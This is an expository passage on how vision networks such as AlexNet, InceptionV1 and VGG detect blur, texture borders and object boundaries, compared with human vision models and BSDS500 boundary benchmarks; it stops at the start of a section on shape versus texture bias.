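The most systematic search for a related kind of unit came from neuroscience. Some neurons in area V4 of the macaque brain, a middle stage in form processing, respond more strongly to shapes with blurred outlines than to shapes with sharp ones. *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (Entezari and Bair, 2019) tested whether AlexNet's units do the same, using the same kind of shapes.

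They rotated 51 simple shapes in steps of 45 degrees, leaving out rotations that looked the same, which gave 362 rotated shapes. They presented each one at seven levels of Gaussian blur, with standard deviations of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, for 2,534 stimuli in all. All the shapes were bright and colorless on a darker background.

For each unit, let b\* be the blur level of its single strongest response, and let m(b) be its average response to all 362 shapes at blur level b. Entezari and Bair used two criteria for blur selectivity, and both require b\* to lie strictly between 0 and 32.

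- The lax criterion requires m(b\*) to be greater than both m(0) and m(32).
- The strict criterion requires m(b\*) to be greater than the response to every individual shape at blur 0 and blur 32.

The strict criterion is hard to meet because an average has to exceed the best single responses. In Conv2, AlexNet's second convolutional layer, 28 of the 256 units met the lax criterion, and seven of those also met the strict one. Unit 118 was the clearest case. Every sharp shape inhibited it, every moderately blurred shape excited it, and it responded most strongly at a blur of 4 pixels.

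To find out what these units respond to in photographs, Entezari and Bair searched 50,000 images (about 36 million patches for Conv2) for the ten patches that most excited each unit and the ten that most inhibited it. They also traced each response back through the weights to see which parts of the patch had caused it. Five of the seven strict units, including unit 118, responded to regions that were blurry throughout. Another, unit 77, often preferred gradual shading, such as reflected light on a rounded surface.

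Unit 41 was the only unit selective for borders between sharp and blurred content, apart from several that met only the lax criterion. Its preferred patches were blurry or blank at the lower left and finely textured at the upper right, and the patches that inhibited it most had the opposite arrangement.

Entezari and Bair then inspected all 256 units in the same way, whether or not they had met a criterion. They judged 36 units (14 percent) to be primarily selective for borders between sharp and blurred regions, and another 16 (6 percent) to be secondarily selective for them. Only one of these 52 units had met the strict criterion. The lax criterion missed at least 24 of them, because only 28 units met it in total.

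The shape test missed most of these border units because it blurred the whole shape equally. A border unit prefers sharp detail in one part of its receptive field and blur in another, so blurring everything strengthens the response from one part and weakens it from the other. For example, the idealized frequency detector from InceptionV1 has a total of zero whenever the same pattern covers both sides, whether that pattern is sharp or blurred. The total is positive only if the left side is sharp and the right side is blurred, a combination the test never included.

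Real shapes are not the same on both sides, so a border unit responds to some of them. But a sharp outline on the unit's preferred side may already excite it, in which case blurring the outline weakens the response. Two of the missed units, 115 and 203, generally responded less with any amount of blur, although both preferred blurred or featureless content on one side in photographs. The colorless shapes were also poorly suited to unit 203, which preferred small red objects against a whitish background.

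The count of 52 depends on subjective judgment, and Entezari and Bair say they want to replace that judgment with quantitative criteria. Some cases are ambiguous, because brightness may contribute to the response of unit 41 and a blurred region is hard to distinguish from a blank one. The inhibiting patches make the judgments more credible, since a unit that responds strongly to one arrangement and is inhibited by its mirror image must be comparing the two sides in some way.

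The AlexNet units depend on polarity, meaning that their response changes with which side has the high-frequency texture and which has the low. Unit 345 in InceptionV1 responds about equally to both arrangements, so the AlexNet units correspond to the high-low frequency detectors that feed unit 345 rather than to unit 345 itself. These units are more common in AlexNet than in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer, where 15 of 256 units (6 percent) are high-low frequency detectors, but the two groups of researchers used different standards for counting.

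In the next two layers of AlexNet, 11 and 9 percent of units met the strict criterion, and many of those in Conv3 were border units. One unit in Conv5 preferred a blurred region surrounded by sharp forms, which it could detect by combining borders of several orientations. In the final layer, which has one unit per category, 36 of the 1,000 units met the strict criterion with larger shapes. They included units for categories with soft or rounded surfaces, such as Shetland sheepdogs and Granny Smith apples, but none were border units. Sharp birds and insects against blurred backgrounds were prominent among the images that inhibited these 36 units.

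The shapes were fairly weak stimuli. Even in the half of Conv2 that is mostly insensitive to color, the strongest response to a shape was on average only slightly over a third of the strongest response to a photograph patch. In the last two layers, it was less than a tenth. A weak response to a drawn stimulus may therefore mean that the drawing lacks something required for a strong response.

*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (2018), an earlier study of AlexNet, uses "boundary" in a different sense, to mean the outline of a simple shape. It describes many units that respond to a particular curvature in that outline. Those in the early layers tolerated changes in position poorly, so only the middle and deeper layers had many units that came close to the V4 neurons. The study doesn't test which cues define the outline.

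### The same detectors in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 as well as InceptionV1. The detectors are single units, and in each network they form a family that covers all orientations. They appear between 29 and 33 percent of the way through each network's layers. This agreement is less meaningful for AlexNet than for the deeper networks, because AlexNet has so few layers that its next one is more than ten percentage points deeper.

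The detectors also seem to work the same way across networks. When Schubert and colleagues factored the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, they again found one component for fine texture and one for coarse texture, with nearly opposite spatial maps. In AlexNet, the detectors are in the second convolutional layer, where Entezari and Bair found their border units. The two groups started from different questions and used different methods, so their agreement is good evidence that the detectors exist.

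Training data could explain why high-low frequency detectors recur across networks. Many ImageNet photographs show a sharp bird or insect against a blurred background, and a network trained on them can use the change in focus to find the object. Schubert and colleagues also found three candidate detectors in a version of AlexNet trained on scenes. They expect most practical datasets to produce these detectors, though one could construct a dataset that doesn't.

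Some neurons in mice make a similar comparison. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used models of recorded neurons to screen more than a million crops from photographs of birds, with the crops' average brightness and contrast equalized. Masks supplied with the photographs separated each bird from its background. The crops that most excited the model neurons were more likely than random crops to contain an object boundary, and the boundary lined up better with the division between the two parts of the neuron's receptive field.

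This is stronger evidence than a page of top images, because it compares the responses with masks that people made. But photographs of birds are a favorable test, since the bird is often in focus and the background isn't. The same neurons might match boundaries less well in photographs where everything is sharp.

All these comparisons concern units or neurons that detect a change in detail. No one seems to have published a search for units like 345 in other networks. It is therefore unknown whether other classifiers also combine frequency changes with color, edges and line ends, and discard polarity in the process.

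### What sparse autoencoders changed

A single label can't describe a polysemantic unit. Olah and colleagues give the example of a unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They attribute such units to superposition, in which a layer spreads each feature over several units so that it can represent more features than it has units. Each unit then helps represent several features, and the images that activate it most strongly may show only some of them.

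A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the underlying features. Gorton approximates the responses of a layer at one image position, written as a list x, by

x ≈ b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction that specifies how much each unit contributes to a component, and each f is that component's strength at this position. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the strengths, so only a few components are active at once. With eight components per unit, the 96 units in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b yield 768 components.

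In this branch, component 95 responds fairly generally to boundaries of one orientation, and unit 376 contributes more to it than any other unit. Another component responds to boundaries of the same orientation that involve fur. As a simplified example, suppose unit 376 has a weight of 0.6 in the general component and 0.5 in the fur component. A clear border without fur might have a strength of 4 in the general component and 0 in the fur component, while a fainter border with fur might have strengths of 2 and 2.4. Unit 376 responds with 2.4 to both borders, but the components' strengths differ because they also depend on the other units in the branch.

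A general boundary component remains after the preference for fur is separated out, which supports the view that the layer represents boundaries as such. This separation also means that "boundary unit" is only an approximate label for unit 376.

However, the way a unit splits into components depends partly on the autoencoder's settings. Gorton's autoencoder split unit 359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, into two single-curve components and one double-curve component. She suspected that the double curve was an error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties, which weakened the double-curve component and strengthened the single-curve ones. She doesn't report the same check for unit 376, so its split between general and furry boundaries could also change with the penalty.

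Gorton looked at photographs from ten levels of activation for each component, which is better than looking only at those that activated it most strongly. She tested the curve components with drawn curves but reports no such test for the boundary components. She calls her paper a very early report that presents examples and doesn't try to establish a general trend.

Component 95 also comes from an autoencoder that was trained only on the 5×5 branch. Gorton later found that many components spread across branches, so this one may be incomplete, because units outside the branch could contribute to the same feature. In her preliminary experiments, mixed4e looked similar to mixed3b, while most components in the much later layer mixed5b were more evenly spread.

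Bozoukov (2025) avoided this restriction by training autoencoders on whole layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e. The autoencoders keep the 32 strongest components at each position and set the rest to zero, instead of using the penalty. In one example, components for animals facing left and right in mixed4b feed a component for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds components for dogs in mixed4d. Units in the 5×5 branches contribute most to this chain.

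He trained on the ten most active positions in each photograph, because most positions show only background. This saves computation but could underrepresent features that produce weak responses, perhaps including faint boundaries. His examples concern animals and colors, and no newer autoencoder study seems to have re-examined the boundary units in mixed3b.

### Scoring single units against human boundaries

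One decisive test would compare a unit's responses with the boundaries that people drew on the Berkeley photographs. The experimenter would run the photographs through the classifier, enlarge each of the unit's response maps to the size of its photograph, thin it to lines and calculate the F-measure, as for any boundary detector.

A fair test would score unit 345 only against roughly vertical boundaries, because it responds only to vertical ones and would otherwise have low recall even if it never missed one. Positions in mixed3b are also 8 pixels apart, which is more than the error that the Berkeley benchmark allows, so the test should permit a larger displacement. Edge and curve units of the same orientation would provide a baseline. It would be especially useful to compare unit 345's responses to equally strong brightness edges that people did and didn't mark, such as the side of a lamp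 post and the side of its shadow.

The closest published result is for whole layers. Hwang and Liu (2015), in *Pixel-wise Deep Learning for Contour Detection*, enlarged the response maps of AlexNet's convolutional units to image size, giving 1,376 values per pixel. They trained a linear support vector machine to predict human-marked boundaries from these values and tested it on 200 photographs from the expanded Berkeley benchmark.

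| Layers used | Units | F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 96 | 0.627 |
| Conv2 | 256 | 0.699 |
| Conv3 | 384 | 0.655 |
| Conv4 | 384 | 0.654 |
| Conv5 | 256 | 0.604 |
| All five | 1,376 | 0.741 |

Conv2 scored highest of the layers tested alone, which fits with its many border units. But Conv1 reached 0.627 with simple edge and color filters, so a layer can score reasonably well without any true boundary units. The support vector machine chose the weights that combined the units, so a layer's high score is little evidence of what each unit detects. The later layers' lower scores may also be partly due to their coarser maps.

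There appear to be no published scores of this kind for single units in a classifier. Network Dissection can't supply them because it has no suitable label for boundaries. The study of mouse neurons comes closer because it uses object masks. One could repeat it with units from InceptionV1.

### Presenting one cue at a time

The other test would use drawn borders that differ in only one property. The table shows the expected responses of three idealized units, all tuned to vertical, to a vertical border.

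| Difference between the two sides | Edge unit | High-low frequency detector | Boundary unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness only | Responds | Little or no response | Responds |
| Color only | Little or no response | Little or no response | Responds |
| Fineness of texture only | Responds to texture elements, not to the border | Responds to one polarity | Responds to both polarities |
| None, same texture on both sides | Responds to texture elements | Little or no response | Little or no response |

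A border made only of line ends would test the remaining cue of unit 345. The experimenter should also record the unit's total before rectification, because one cue alone may be too weak to overcome a negative bias. With a bias of −2, two cues that contribute 1.5 each would produce no response separately but a response of 1 together. Someone who tested the cues separately and looked only at the rectified output could wrongly conclude that neither cue affects the unit.

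Neuroscientists already have suitable stimuli. DiMattina and Baker (2018), in *How texture elements are combined to detect boundaries*, joined textures made of small Gabor patches that differed in contrast and measured how well people could use the resulting borders. Entezari and Bair likewise conclude that their shapes need supplementing with images that have explicit borders between sharp and blurred regions.

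Texture experiments on classifiers have mostly used uniformly textured images. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) compares how units in the first two layers of a network respond to natural textures and to noise with the same simpler statistics. The measure is (T − N) / (T + N), where T is a unit's response to a texture and N is its response to the matched noise, so it is zero if the unit responds equally to both. It was higher in the second layer than in the first, much as it is higher in the brain's second visual area than in its first. Second-layer units are therefore sensitive to structure beyond these simpler statistics, but the stimuli contained no borders between textures.

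No published experiment seems to have tested a classifier's boundary units with each cue separately. If unit 345 responded only to brightness steps, its other inputs would matter little on their own, and "edge unit" would be the better label. If it responded to each cue and to both polarities, it would be as flexible as its weights suggest. It could still respond to the edge of a shadow, though, so only a comparison with boundaries drawn by people could show how often its responses mark the border of an object.

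## The learned units compared with boundary detectors from computer vision

We can compare the steps that lead to unit 345 with those of the Berkeley detector, although nobody has published benchmark scores for single boundary units. Several groups have measured how well whole layers of a classifier predict the boundaries that people draw.

### Two computations side by side

The table follows the texture cue, which goes through the most steps in both systems.

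| Step | Berkeley detector | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the image | 13 hand-designed filters at every pixel | 64 learned filters in conv2d0, followed by two more learned layers |
| Describe the local pattern | One texton label per pixel | Graded responses of conv2d2 units to fine and coarse texture |
| Compare the two sides | χ² between the texton histograms of two half-discs | Opposed weights in the high-low frequency detectors of mixed3a |
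| Ignore polarity | χ² stays the same if the halves swap | Unit 345 adds detectors of both polarities |
| Sharpen the position | A parabola fitted across the boundary | No such step |
| Combine with other cues | Weighted sum, then a logistic function | Weighted sum with a bias, then a ReLU |

The two systems are most alike in their early filters. Both use small oriented filters that respond to bars and steps, although the network learned its filters in training and Martin and colleagues chose theirs. Both also represent color as contrasts between opposing colors, such as blue and yellow.

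The next step differs more. A texton label is all or nothing, so a pixel whose filter responses lie halfway between two textons counts entirely toward one of them. In conv2d2, several units can respond to the same spot, each to a different degree. A network trained in the usual way needs graded responses like these. Training adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would alter the final answer. A tiny change in a filter usually leaves a texton label unchanged, which would give training no information about how to adjust the filter.

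Both systems compare the two sides by adding up evidence over an area, mostly ignoring where each texture element lies within it. But χ² can't exceed 1, whereas the frequency detector computes a difference that has no such limit and grows with the responses the detector receives.

The last step is almost the same in both. The boundary detector applies a logistic function to its weighted sum, and the learned unit applies a ReLU. Both functions rise with the sum, so they preserve the ranking of strong candidates. The ReLU outputs zero for every sum below its threshold, so it loses the ranking of those candidates, which the logistic function keeps.

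### The filter-rectify-filter model

Vision scientists have long used a model of the same general form, called filter-rectify-filter, to explain how people see borders between textures of equal brightness. Small filters respond to the elements of a texture, rectification removes the sign of their responses, and larger filters compare the results across the border.

Suppose fine stripes on the left alternate between 0.8 above and 0.8 below the average brightness, and those on the right between 0.2 above and 0.2 below. A large filter that subtracts the right average from the left average gives 0 − 0 = 0. If we take absolute values first, the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, and the same filter gives 0.6. This rectification has to come between the two filters, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of the pixels.

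The high-low frequency detectors fit this form well. The early layers act as the small filters, and the detectors' own opposed weights act as the large one. The texture gradient fits more loosely because it assigns textons instead of rectifying and uses χ² instead of a second filter.

DiMattina and Baker (2019), in *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, built the model as a small neural network and fitted it to people's answers. Participants saw a disc of texture for a tenth of a second and judged whether the border across it leaned left or right. The two halves had the same average brightness but different contrast. In the model, the small filters measure oriented energy, much as complex cells do, and there is one large filter for each answer. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the pooled outputs of the small filters, a large filter produces

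s = |w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … |^α

and the probability of answering "right" is a logistic function of the difference between the two values of s, plus a constant. Earlier models had usually fixed the shape of the large filters in advance. Here the fitting procedure estimated both the weights and the exponent α from thousands of answers per person.

The absolute value makes the model insensitive to polarity. DiMattina and Baker point out that without it the model would need four large filters instead of two, since either half could have the higher contrast. InceptionV1 uses separate frequency detectors for opposite polarities, and their sum in unit 345 corresponds to α = 1.

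For people, α was usually higher, with a median of about 2 in the main experiment and about 1.5 when the contrast difference stayed near the threshold of visibility, so large differences counted disproportionately. A negative bias in a unit has a partly similar effect because it removes small differences, but this doesn't show that the network and the visual system follow the same curve.

The weights also depended on the task. When the border leaned 45 degrees either way, people gave about equal weight to all parts of both halves, as the Berkeley detector does in its half-discs. When it was only 6 or 7 degrees from vertical, they relied mostly on the texture near the border. In both cases their weights resembled those of an ideal observer. A trained classifier has fixed weights, so a single unit can't adjust them to the task, though different units could suit different tasks.

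Another experiment bears more directly on how the two computer systems differ. DiMattina and Baker used a texture containing small patches with two perpendicular orientations, and asked when the model should combine the orientations. With late summation, each orientation has its own pair of large filters, and the model adds their outputs. With early summation, each large filter receives both orientations. The early version fitted all three participants' answers better, with very strong statistical support. However, the two versions predicted nearly the same percentages of correct answers, and the small difference was so clear because there were many trials.

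The frequency detectors use early summation, because they combine several fine-texture units before comparing the two sides. χ² is closer to late summation, because it compares the share of each texton separately and then adds the results. People's preference for early summation shows that combining different texture responses before the comparison is a plausible way to find a border. It doesn't make the network the better model of human vision in general, because both orientations in these images changed contrast together.

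### Texture borders and shadows

People can also use a filter-rectify-filter process for what looks like a simple brightness task. DiMattina and Baker (2021), in *Segmenting surface boundaries using luminance cues*, scattered black and white spots over a gray disc, with more white spots on one side and more black spots on the other. The sides differ in average brightness but have no sharp step between them. One large filter could in principle detect the difference.

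To test that idea, DiMattina and Baker kept the difference in brightness constant and added equal numbers of black and white spots to both sides. They also varied the contrast of the spots. A model with a single filtering stage could explain people's answers in these experiments only if it also adjusted for the overall contrast of the image.

In the last experiment, DiMattina and Baker laid an ordinary brightness step over the spots and told people to ignore it. People could do this when the step was perpendicular to the border between the spots. When the step and the border had the same orientation, the step helped or hurt depending on which side was brighter. The single-stage model failed here even with the contrast adjustment, while the filter-rectify-filter model fitted the answers well. DiMattina and Baker suggest that such a mechanism could help people find surfaces in scenes where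 shadows create brightness steps.

A second filtering stage can measure changes in the surface separately from changes in the light, such as the lamp post's shadow on the pavement. However, unit 345 also adds in brightness edges, so a shadow can still excite it.

The advantage on real photographs seems modest. *Distinguishing shadows from surface boundaries using local achromatic cues* describes classifiers that label an image patch as the edge of an object or of a shadow. Classifiers using a bank of Gabor filters were correct on 78.5 percent of one set of examples and 70.8 percent of another. Adding a layer of six filter-rectify-filter units raised these figures to 80.3 and 73.8 percent. The larger model approached 90 percent on the training images, so a good deal of what it learned did not apply to new photographs.

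### Where their responses should differ

Texton histograms can register many kinds of change in texture, while a pair of fine and coarse detectors registers mainly changes between fine and coarse texture. If a border has vertical stripes on its left and horizontal stripes of the same width and contrast on its right, texton histograms should be able to register it, but the detector pair would probably respond weakly. This is a deduction from the two designs, not an experimental result.

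The vertical and horizontal stripes produce different textons, so their histograms have little in common and χ² is close to 1. The frequency detector uses fine-texture and coarse-texture signals that depend very little on orientation. Both signals are about equal on the two sides, so the opposed weights cancel them. In the models of human vision, suppose the vertical channel responds with 0.8 on the left and 0 on the right, and the horizontal channel does the reverse. Comparing the two sides within each channel and then adding the differences gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, while adding the channels before comparing the sides gives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Adding the channels first could still reveal the border if they had weights of opposite sign, but the frequency detector gives them roughly the same weight.

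InceptionV1 might still represent the border, because this deduction applies only to the frequency cue. Horizontal stripes end at the border, so the end-of-line units that feed unit 345 might respond. A few units in conv2d2 also respond to one texture beside another. Recordings of the units' responses would be needed to find out how much these other cues compensate.

A shadow across uniform gravel should produce the opposite difference between the two systems. Textons distinguish levels of contrast as well as patterns, so the same gravel can receive different labels in sun and shade, which raises the texture gradient at the shadow's edge. The idealized frequency detector cancels this change in contrast, so the network's frequency cue should be less sensitive than the texture gradient to this false boundary. However, both systems also measure brightness, and that cue would respond to the shadow's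 edge.

They also use image areas of very different sizes. On a test image 240 pixels wide, the Berkeley detector's texture disc is just under 12 pixels across, or about 5 percent of the width. Unit 345 has a theoretical receptive field of 91 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, or about 41 percent. Its effective receptive field is smaller, but the unit can probably still use much longer stretches of a contour than the disc covers.

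The two systems also handle orientation differently. The Berkeley detector applies one formula at eight angles, so it can detect the same kinds of boundaries at each angle. InceptionV1 had to learn separate units for different orientations, and its architecture doesn't guarantee that vertical and horizontal boundary units use their cues in the same proportions.

Training is probably the most important difference. Martin and colleagues designed most of the Berkeley detector and fitted just three weights and a constant to boundaries that people had drawn. Unit 345 has 6,400 connections, from 256 units at 25 positions, and training set all of them using only the category of each photograph. The unit could learn to respond to boundaries only because this helped the network classify photographs. If responding to a shadow's edge also helps with classification, or at least does no harm, training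 does not penalize it. The Berkeley detector's training counts that response as an error if people had not drawn a boundary there.

The Berkeley benchmark also penalizes a displaced line, but locating a cat's outline to within two pixels does little to help a classifier recognize the cat.

### Boundaries from a pretrained classifier

Most later work uses the enlarged Berkeley benchmark, BSDS500, which has 200 photographs for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing. A detected boundary pixel can be matched to one marked by a person if the two are within 0.75 percent of the image diagonal, or about 4.3 pixels. The main score is still the best F-measure, now usually called ODS, but scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable because the images differ. The published version of gPb that divides the image into regions scores 0.726 on BSDS500.

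The linear classifier that Hwang and Liu trained on AlexNet's units scored 0.741, slightly higher than this. They describe no step that changes AlexNet's weights, so units trained to name objects supported a better boundary map than hand-designed cues with global grouping. Some of that score came from averaging the results for each test image at its original size and double size.

Bertasius, Shi and Torresani (2015), in *High-for-Low and Low-for-High*, used the deeper VGG network and kept the weights of all 16 convolutional layers fixed.

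1. An existing detector called Structured Edges, which uses hand-designed features, proposes points that might lie on a contour.
2. The photograph is enlarged to about 1,100 × 1,100 pixels and passes through VGG, which reduces the loss of position in its pooling layers.
3. For each proposed point, the detector finds the four nearest positions in every layer and averages their responses. This gives 5,504 numbers, one for each unit.
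4. Two newly trained layers turn these numbers into a prediction of the share of people who marked a boundary at that point.

Bertasius and colleagues trained the last two layers on 80,000 points, split equally among those with low, medium and high agreement between people. They later added points that the network had wrongly rejected. The trained network scored 0.77, compared with 0.75 for Structured Edges alone.

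Structured Edges removed most pixels first, so VGG's features only had to separate the likely candidates. Bertasius and colleagues say they could have skipped this filtering and used it to save computation, but they report no score without it. It is therefore unclear whether the features could have found the contours without help. If they could, the rise of 0.02 understates what the classifier contributes, and if they couldn't, the score of 0.77 overstates it.

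To see which layers mattered, they replaced the two trained layers with a linear model and plotted the size of its weights. Many of the largest weights were on features from the deepest layers, which they take as evidence that knowledge of objects helps find boundaries. Hwang and Liu found almost the reverse in AlexNet. When they tested each layer alone, the second scored highest and the fifth scored lowest.

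The different tasks may explain much of this. Hwang and Liu's classifier had to find contours among all the pixels, and local changes in brightness, color and texture are very useful for that. Bertasius and colleagues' candidates had already passed a test of local change, so the remaining task was to decide which changes people would mark, and information about objects is more useful for that. Weight size is also a poor measure of importance when units have different ranges of response, because a unit with small responses needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Bertasius and colleagues' plot therefore doesn't show that the early layers contribute little.

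They also tested their detector on a stricter version of the benchmark, with only the boundaries that every annotator marked. In the usual version, about 30 percent of the boundaries were marked by only one or two annotators. On the stricter version, the detector's score fell from 0.77 to 0.65, which was still the highest of the methods compared, but by only 0.01. A good score on the usual benchmark therefore depends partly on finding boundaries that most annotators left out.

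### Training the whole network on boundaries

Xie and Tu (2015), in *Holistically-Nested Edge Detection*, also started from a VGG classifier but fine-tuned all its weights. They removed the last pooling layer and everything after it, then attached a small output layer to the last convolutional layer of each of the five remaining stages. Each output layer produces a boundary map, which is enlarged to the size of the photograph. The final step adds the maps together using learned weights.

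Training compares all five maps and the combined map with the human boundaries. About 90 percent of pixels are not on a boundary, so a network could get most of them right by marking nothing. To prevent this, training weights the error on each boundary pixel by the share of non-boundary pixels, and the error on every other pixel by the share of boundary pixels. Xie and Tu also counted a pixel as a boundary only if at least three people had marked it, because the deep, coarse outputs could not match fainter details and training became unstable.

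| Output | VGG layer | Receptive field | Spacing of positions | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | conv1_2 | 5 pixels | 1 pixel | 0.595 |
| 2 | conv2_2 | 14 pixels | 2 pixels | 0.697 |
| 3 | conv3_3 | 40 pixels | 4 pixels | 0.738 |
| 4 | conv4_3 | 92 pixels | 8 pixels | 0.740 |
| 5 | conv5_3 | 196 pixels | 16 pixels | 0.606 |
| Learned combination | all five | – | – | 0.782 |

The middle outputs do best. Their receptive fields are about the size of those in InceptionV1's mixed3a and mixed3b, where the frequency detectors and boundary units are. The scores for outputs 2 and 3 need some caution because they exactly match, on all three measures, the scores Xie and Tu list for two competing network designs. One set may be a copying error.

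A layer with a low score can still improve the average. Averaging the first four maps gave 0.760, and adding the fifth raised this to 0.774, although the fifth scored only 0.606 alone. The fifth map is too coarse to place a line accurately, but it can help identify which lines belong to large objects. Similarly, gPb combined a global signal with local gradients, and each made up for weaknesses in the other.

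Xie and Tu observed that detectors based on deep networks lost more precision than older methods when they had to find nearly all the marked boundaries. They suggested that deep features favor the outlines of whole objects and miss weak edges. Their own detector lost less precision, probably because they also trained its early outputs directly.

A retrained version scored 0.790. In a separate test, adding 100 photographs to the training set raised the original score from 0.782 to 0.797. So with 200 training photographs, the amount of human data limited the detector at least as much as its design did.

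The same design also shows better how useful depth can be than the stereo filters of Mély and colleagues did. On indoor scenes recorded with a depth sensor, Xie and Tu's detector scored 0.720 with color images, 0.682 with depth and 0.746 with both. Adding raw depth values brought no notable improvement, and depth helped only after Xie and Tu converted it by hand into horizontal disparity, height above the ground and the angle of each surface to gravity. So even a network that learns its own brightness and color features can benefit from a hand-designed description of a cue, at least when it has few training examples.

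### Why fine-tuning hides what the classifier knew

Xie and Tu's training changed VGG's weights using human boundary maps, so 0.782 does not measure how much VGG had already learned about boundaries from classifying photographs. A unit that detects boundaries after this training may have responded to something else before it. The pretraining may have helped mainly by providing a good starting point from which 200 photographs were enough for the boundary training.

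Their own comparison shows that the new training strongly shapes the layers. They trained another version from the same classifier, comparing only the combined map with the human boundaries. It scored nearly as high, at 0.771, but its separate outputs lacked the orderly progression from local detail to whole objects, and the later ones missed many important edges. If the layer-by-layer pattern came from the original classifier alone, both versions should have shown it.

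A fairer test keeps the classifier frozen and trains only a simple readout, as Hwang and Liu did. Even then, the readout could subtract texture units from edge units and obtain a boundary signal that no single unit has. The score measures what information is available in a layer, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses it.

The readout should also be tested on the same network with random weights, because a trained readout can select useful filters from the thousands in a random network. Neither Hwang and Liu nor Bertasius and colleagues report such a control, so it is unclear how much of the 0.741 or 0.77 score comes from learning to classify.

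Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, includes this control for a vision transformer. Instead of sliding filters over the image, this kind of network divides it into patches and repeatedly updates each patch using information from all the others. Sanghavi froze a transformer trained only for classification and fed it the BSDS500 photographs. At each of 13 layers, a linear readout used the 768 numbers for a patch of 16 × 16 pixels to predict whether a boundary marked by most of the annotators passed through the patch.

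The scores are average precision, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall. Since 34 percent of the test patches contain a boundary, guessing would score about 0.34.

| Layer | Trained network | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 |

Training on categories clearly made boundaries easier to read out, with a gain of about 0.23 in layers 5 and 6. But the random network already scores about 0.26 above guessing, so roughly half of the best layer's score above guessing comes from the architecture, the photographs and the readout. If convolutional networks behave similarly, and they may not, scores from frozen networks without a random-network control overstate what the classifier learned about boundaries.

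A readout with a hidden layer reached a peak average precision of 0.826, no better than the linear readout. Martin and colleagues found something somewhat similar: given good cues, more complicated classifiers hardly improved on a weighted sum. The boundary information falls almost to the random level by the last layer, presumably because the network only has to output the category.

These scores can't be compared with the F-measures above, because marking a whole patch as containing a boundary is much easier than drawing a thin line in the right place. Sanghavi also tested whether removing or replacing part of the network's internal signal had an effect, but only for depth. The boundary results therefore show that the information is present, but they don't show whether the transformer relies on it to recognize objects.

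The equivalent experiment for InceptionV1 would train the same readout on three versions of mixed3b, one with its learned weights, one with random weights, and one without its boundary units. If the readout did much worse without the boundary units, that would considerably strengthen the case that they hold boundary information the other units don't, while no change would suggest that the other units carry the same information.

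### Boundary detection in 2025 and 2026

The newest detectors score well above people on the benchmark. The table combines the results that Xie and Tu list, results from the studies discussed above, and a comparison by Nakamura, Iino and colleagues (2026) in *EasyControlEdge*.

| Detector | What training on human boundaries sets | F-measure on BSDS500 |
|---|---|---|
| Canny | Nothing | 0.600 |
| gPb with regions | The weights of the cues | 0.726 |
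| Hwang and Liu | A linear readout from AlexNet | 0.741 |
| Structured Edges | A set of decision trees on hand-designed features | 0.746 |
| Bertasius and colleagues | Two layers on top of a frozen VGG | 0.77 |
| Xie and Tu, retrained | The whole of a trimmed VGG | 0.790 |
| DiffusionEdge | A network that refines its map step by step | 0.834 |
| EasyControlEdge | Small additions to an image generator | 0.857 |
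| GED | An adapted image generator | 0.859 |
| People | – | 0.80 |

Canny's score depends heavily on its settings. *From the Superderivative to a Relative-Gradient Edge Operator* (2026) reports 0.658 with one well-chosen amount of blur for all images, and 0.679 when the blur is adjusted for each image. These scores are for the validation photographs, so they aren't strictly comparable with the usual figure of 0.600, but they suggest that figure understates how well a brightness detector can do. The gap between Canny and gPb is probably smaller than the table implies.

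The leading systems no longer start from classifiers. GED builds on Stable Diffusion and EasyControlEdge on FLUX, both of which generate images from text. Nakamura and colleagues freeze FLUX's original weights but insert small trained components into each of its blocks, which changes the signals inside it, whereas reading out an untouched network does not. A generator also has to draw outlines and textures in detail, which a classifier doesn't, so these systems' scores are very weak evidence of what units like 345 learn.

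Small differences between recent detectors, such as GED's lead of 0.002 over EasyControlEdge, are also weak evidence that one is better. *PEdger++* (2025) describes the common practice of training one version of a detector on the Berkeley photographs alone and another with additional images from the PASCAL Context collection. Two detectors can therefore have been trained on very different amounts of data.

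A score above 0.80 also doesn't mean these detectors understand boundaries better than people, for much the same reason as for the combined cues of Mély and colleagues. A detector can learn which contours people are likely to mark and use the threshold that gives the best total score, while a person draws one set of boundaries without knowing what other people marked.

Precise position is still a weakness. Most evaluations thin the boundary map to narrow lines before scoring it, which hides blurred or thick responses. *EasyControlEdge* also reports scores without thinning. GED fell to 0.678 in the paper's own reimplementation, and DiffusionEdge fell to 0.749. EasyControlEdge scored 0.790 when it produced its map in one step and 0.803 to 0.807 when it used several. *MatchED* (2026) also includes a separate measure of how crisp the unprocessed lines are.

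Nakamura and colleagues attribute thick lines partly to the network shrinking the image and later enlarging it. InceptionV1 also shrinks the image, to 28 × 28 positions by mixed3b, but never enlarges it. Even a readout that correctly identified every boundary from that layer would have to recover most of each boundary's fine position from the relative responses of neighboring units, or from an earlier layer.

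## Measuring whether a classifier relies on shape or texture

A classifier can contain a lot of information about boundaries and still name objects by their texture. To find out what its answers depend on, researchers alter the shape or texture in a picture and record how the answers change. The best-known test uses pictures in which shape and texture indicate different objects. Newer tests remove one cue or rearrange the parts of an object, and some of their results seem to contradict those of the older test.

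### Making shape and texture disagree

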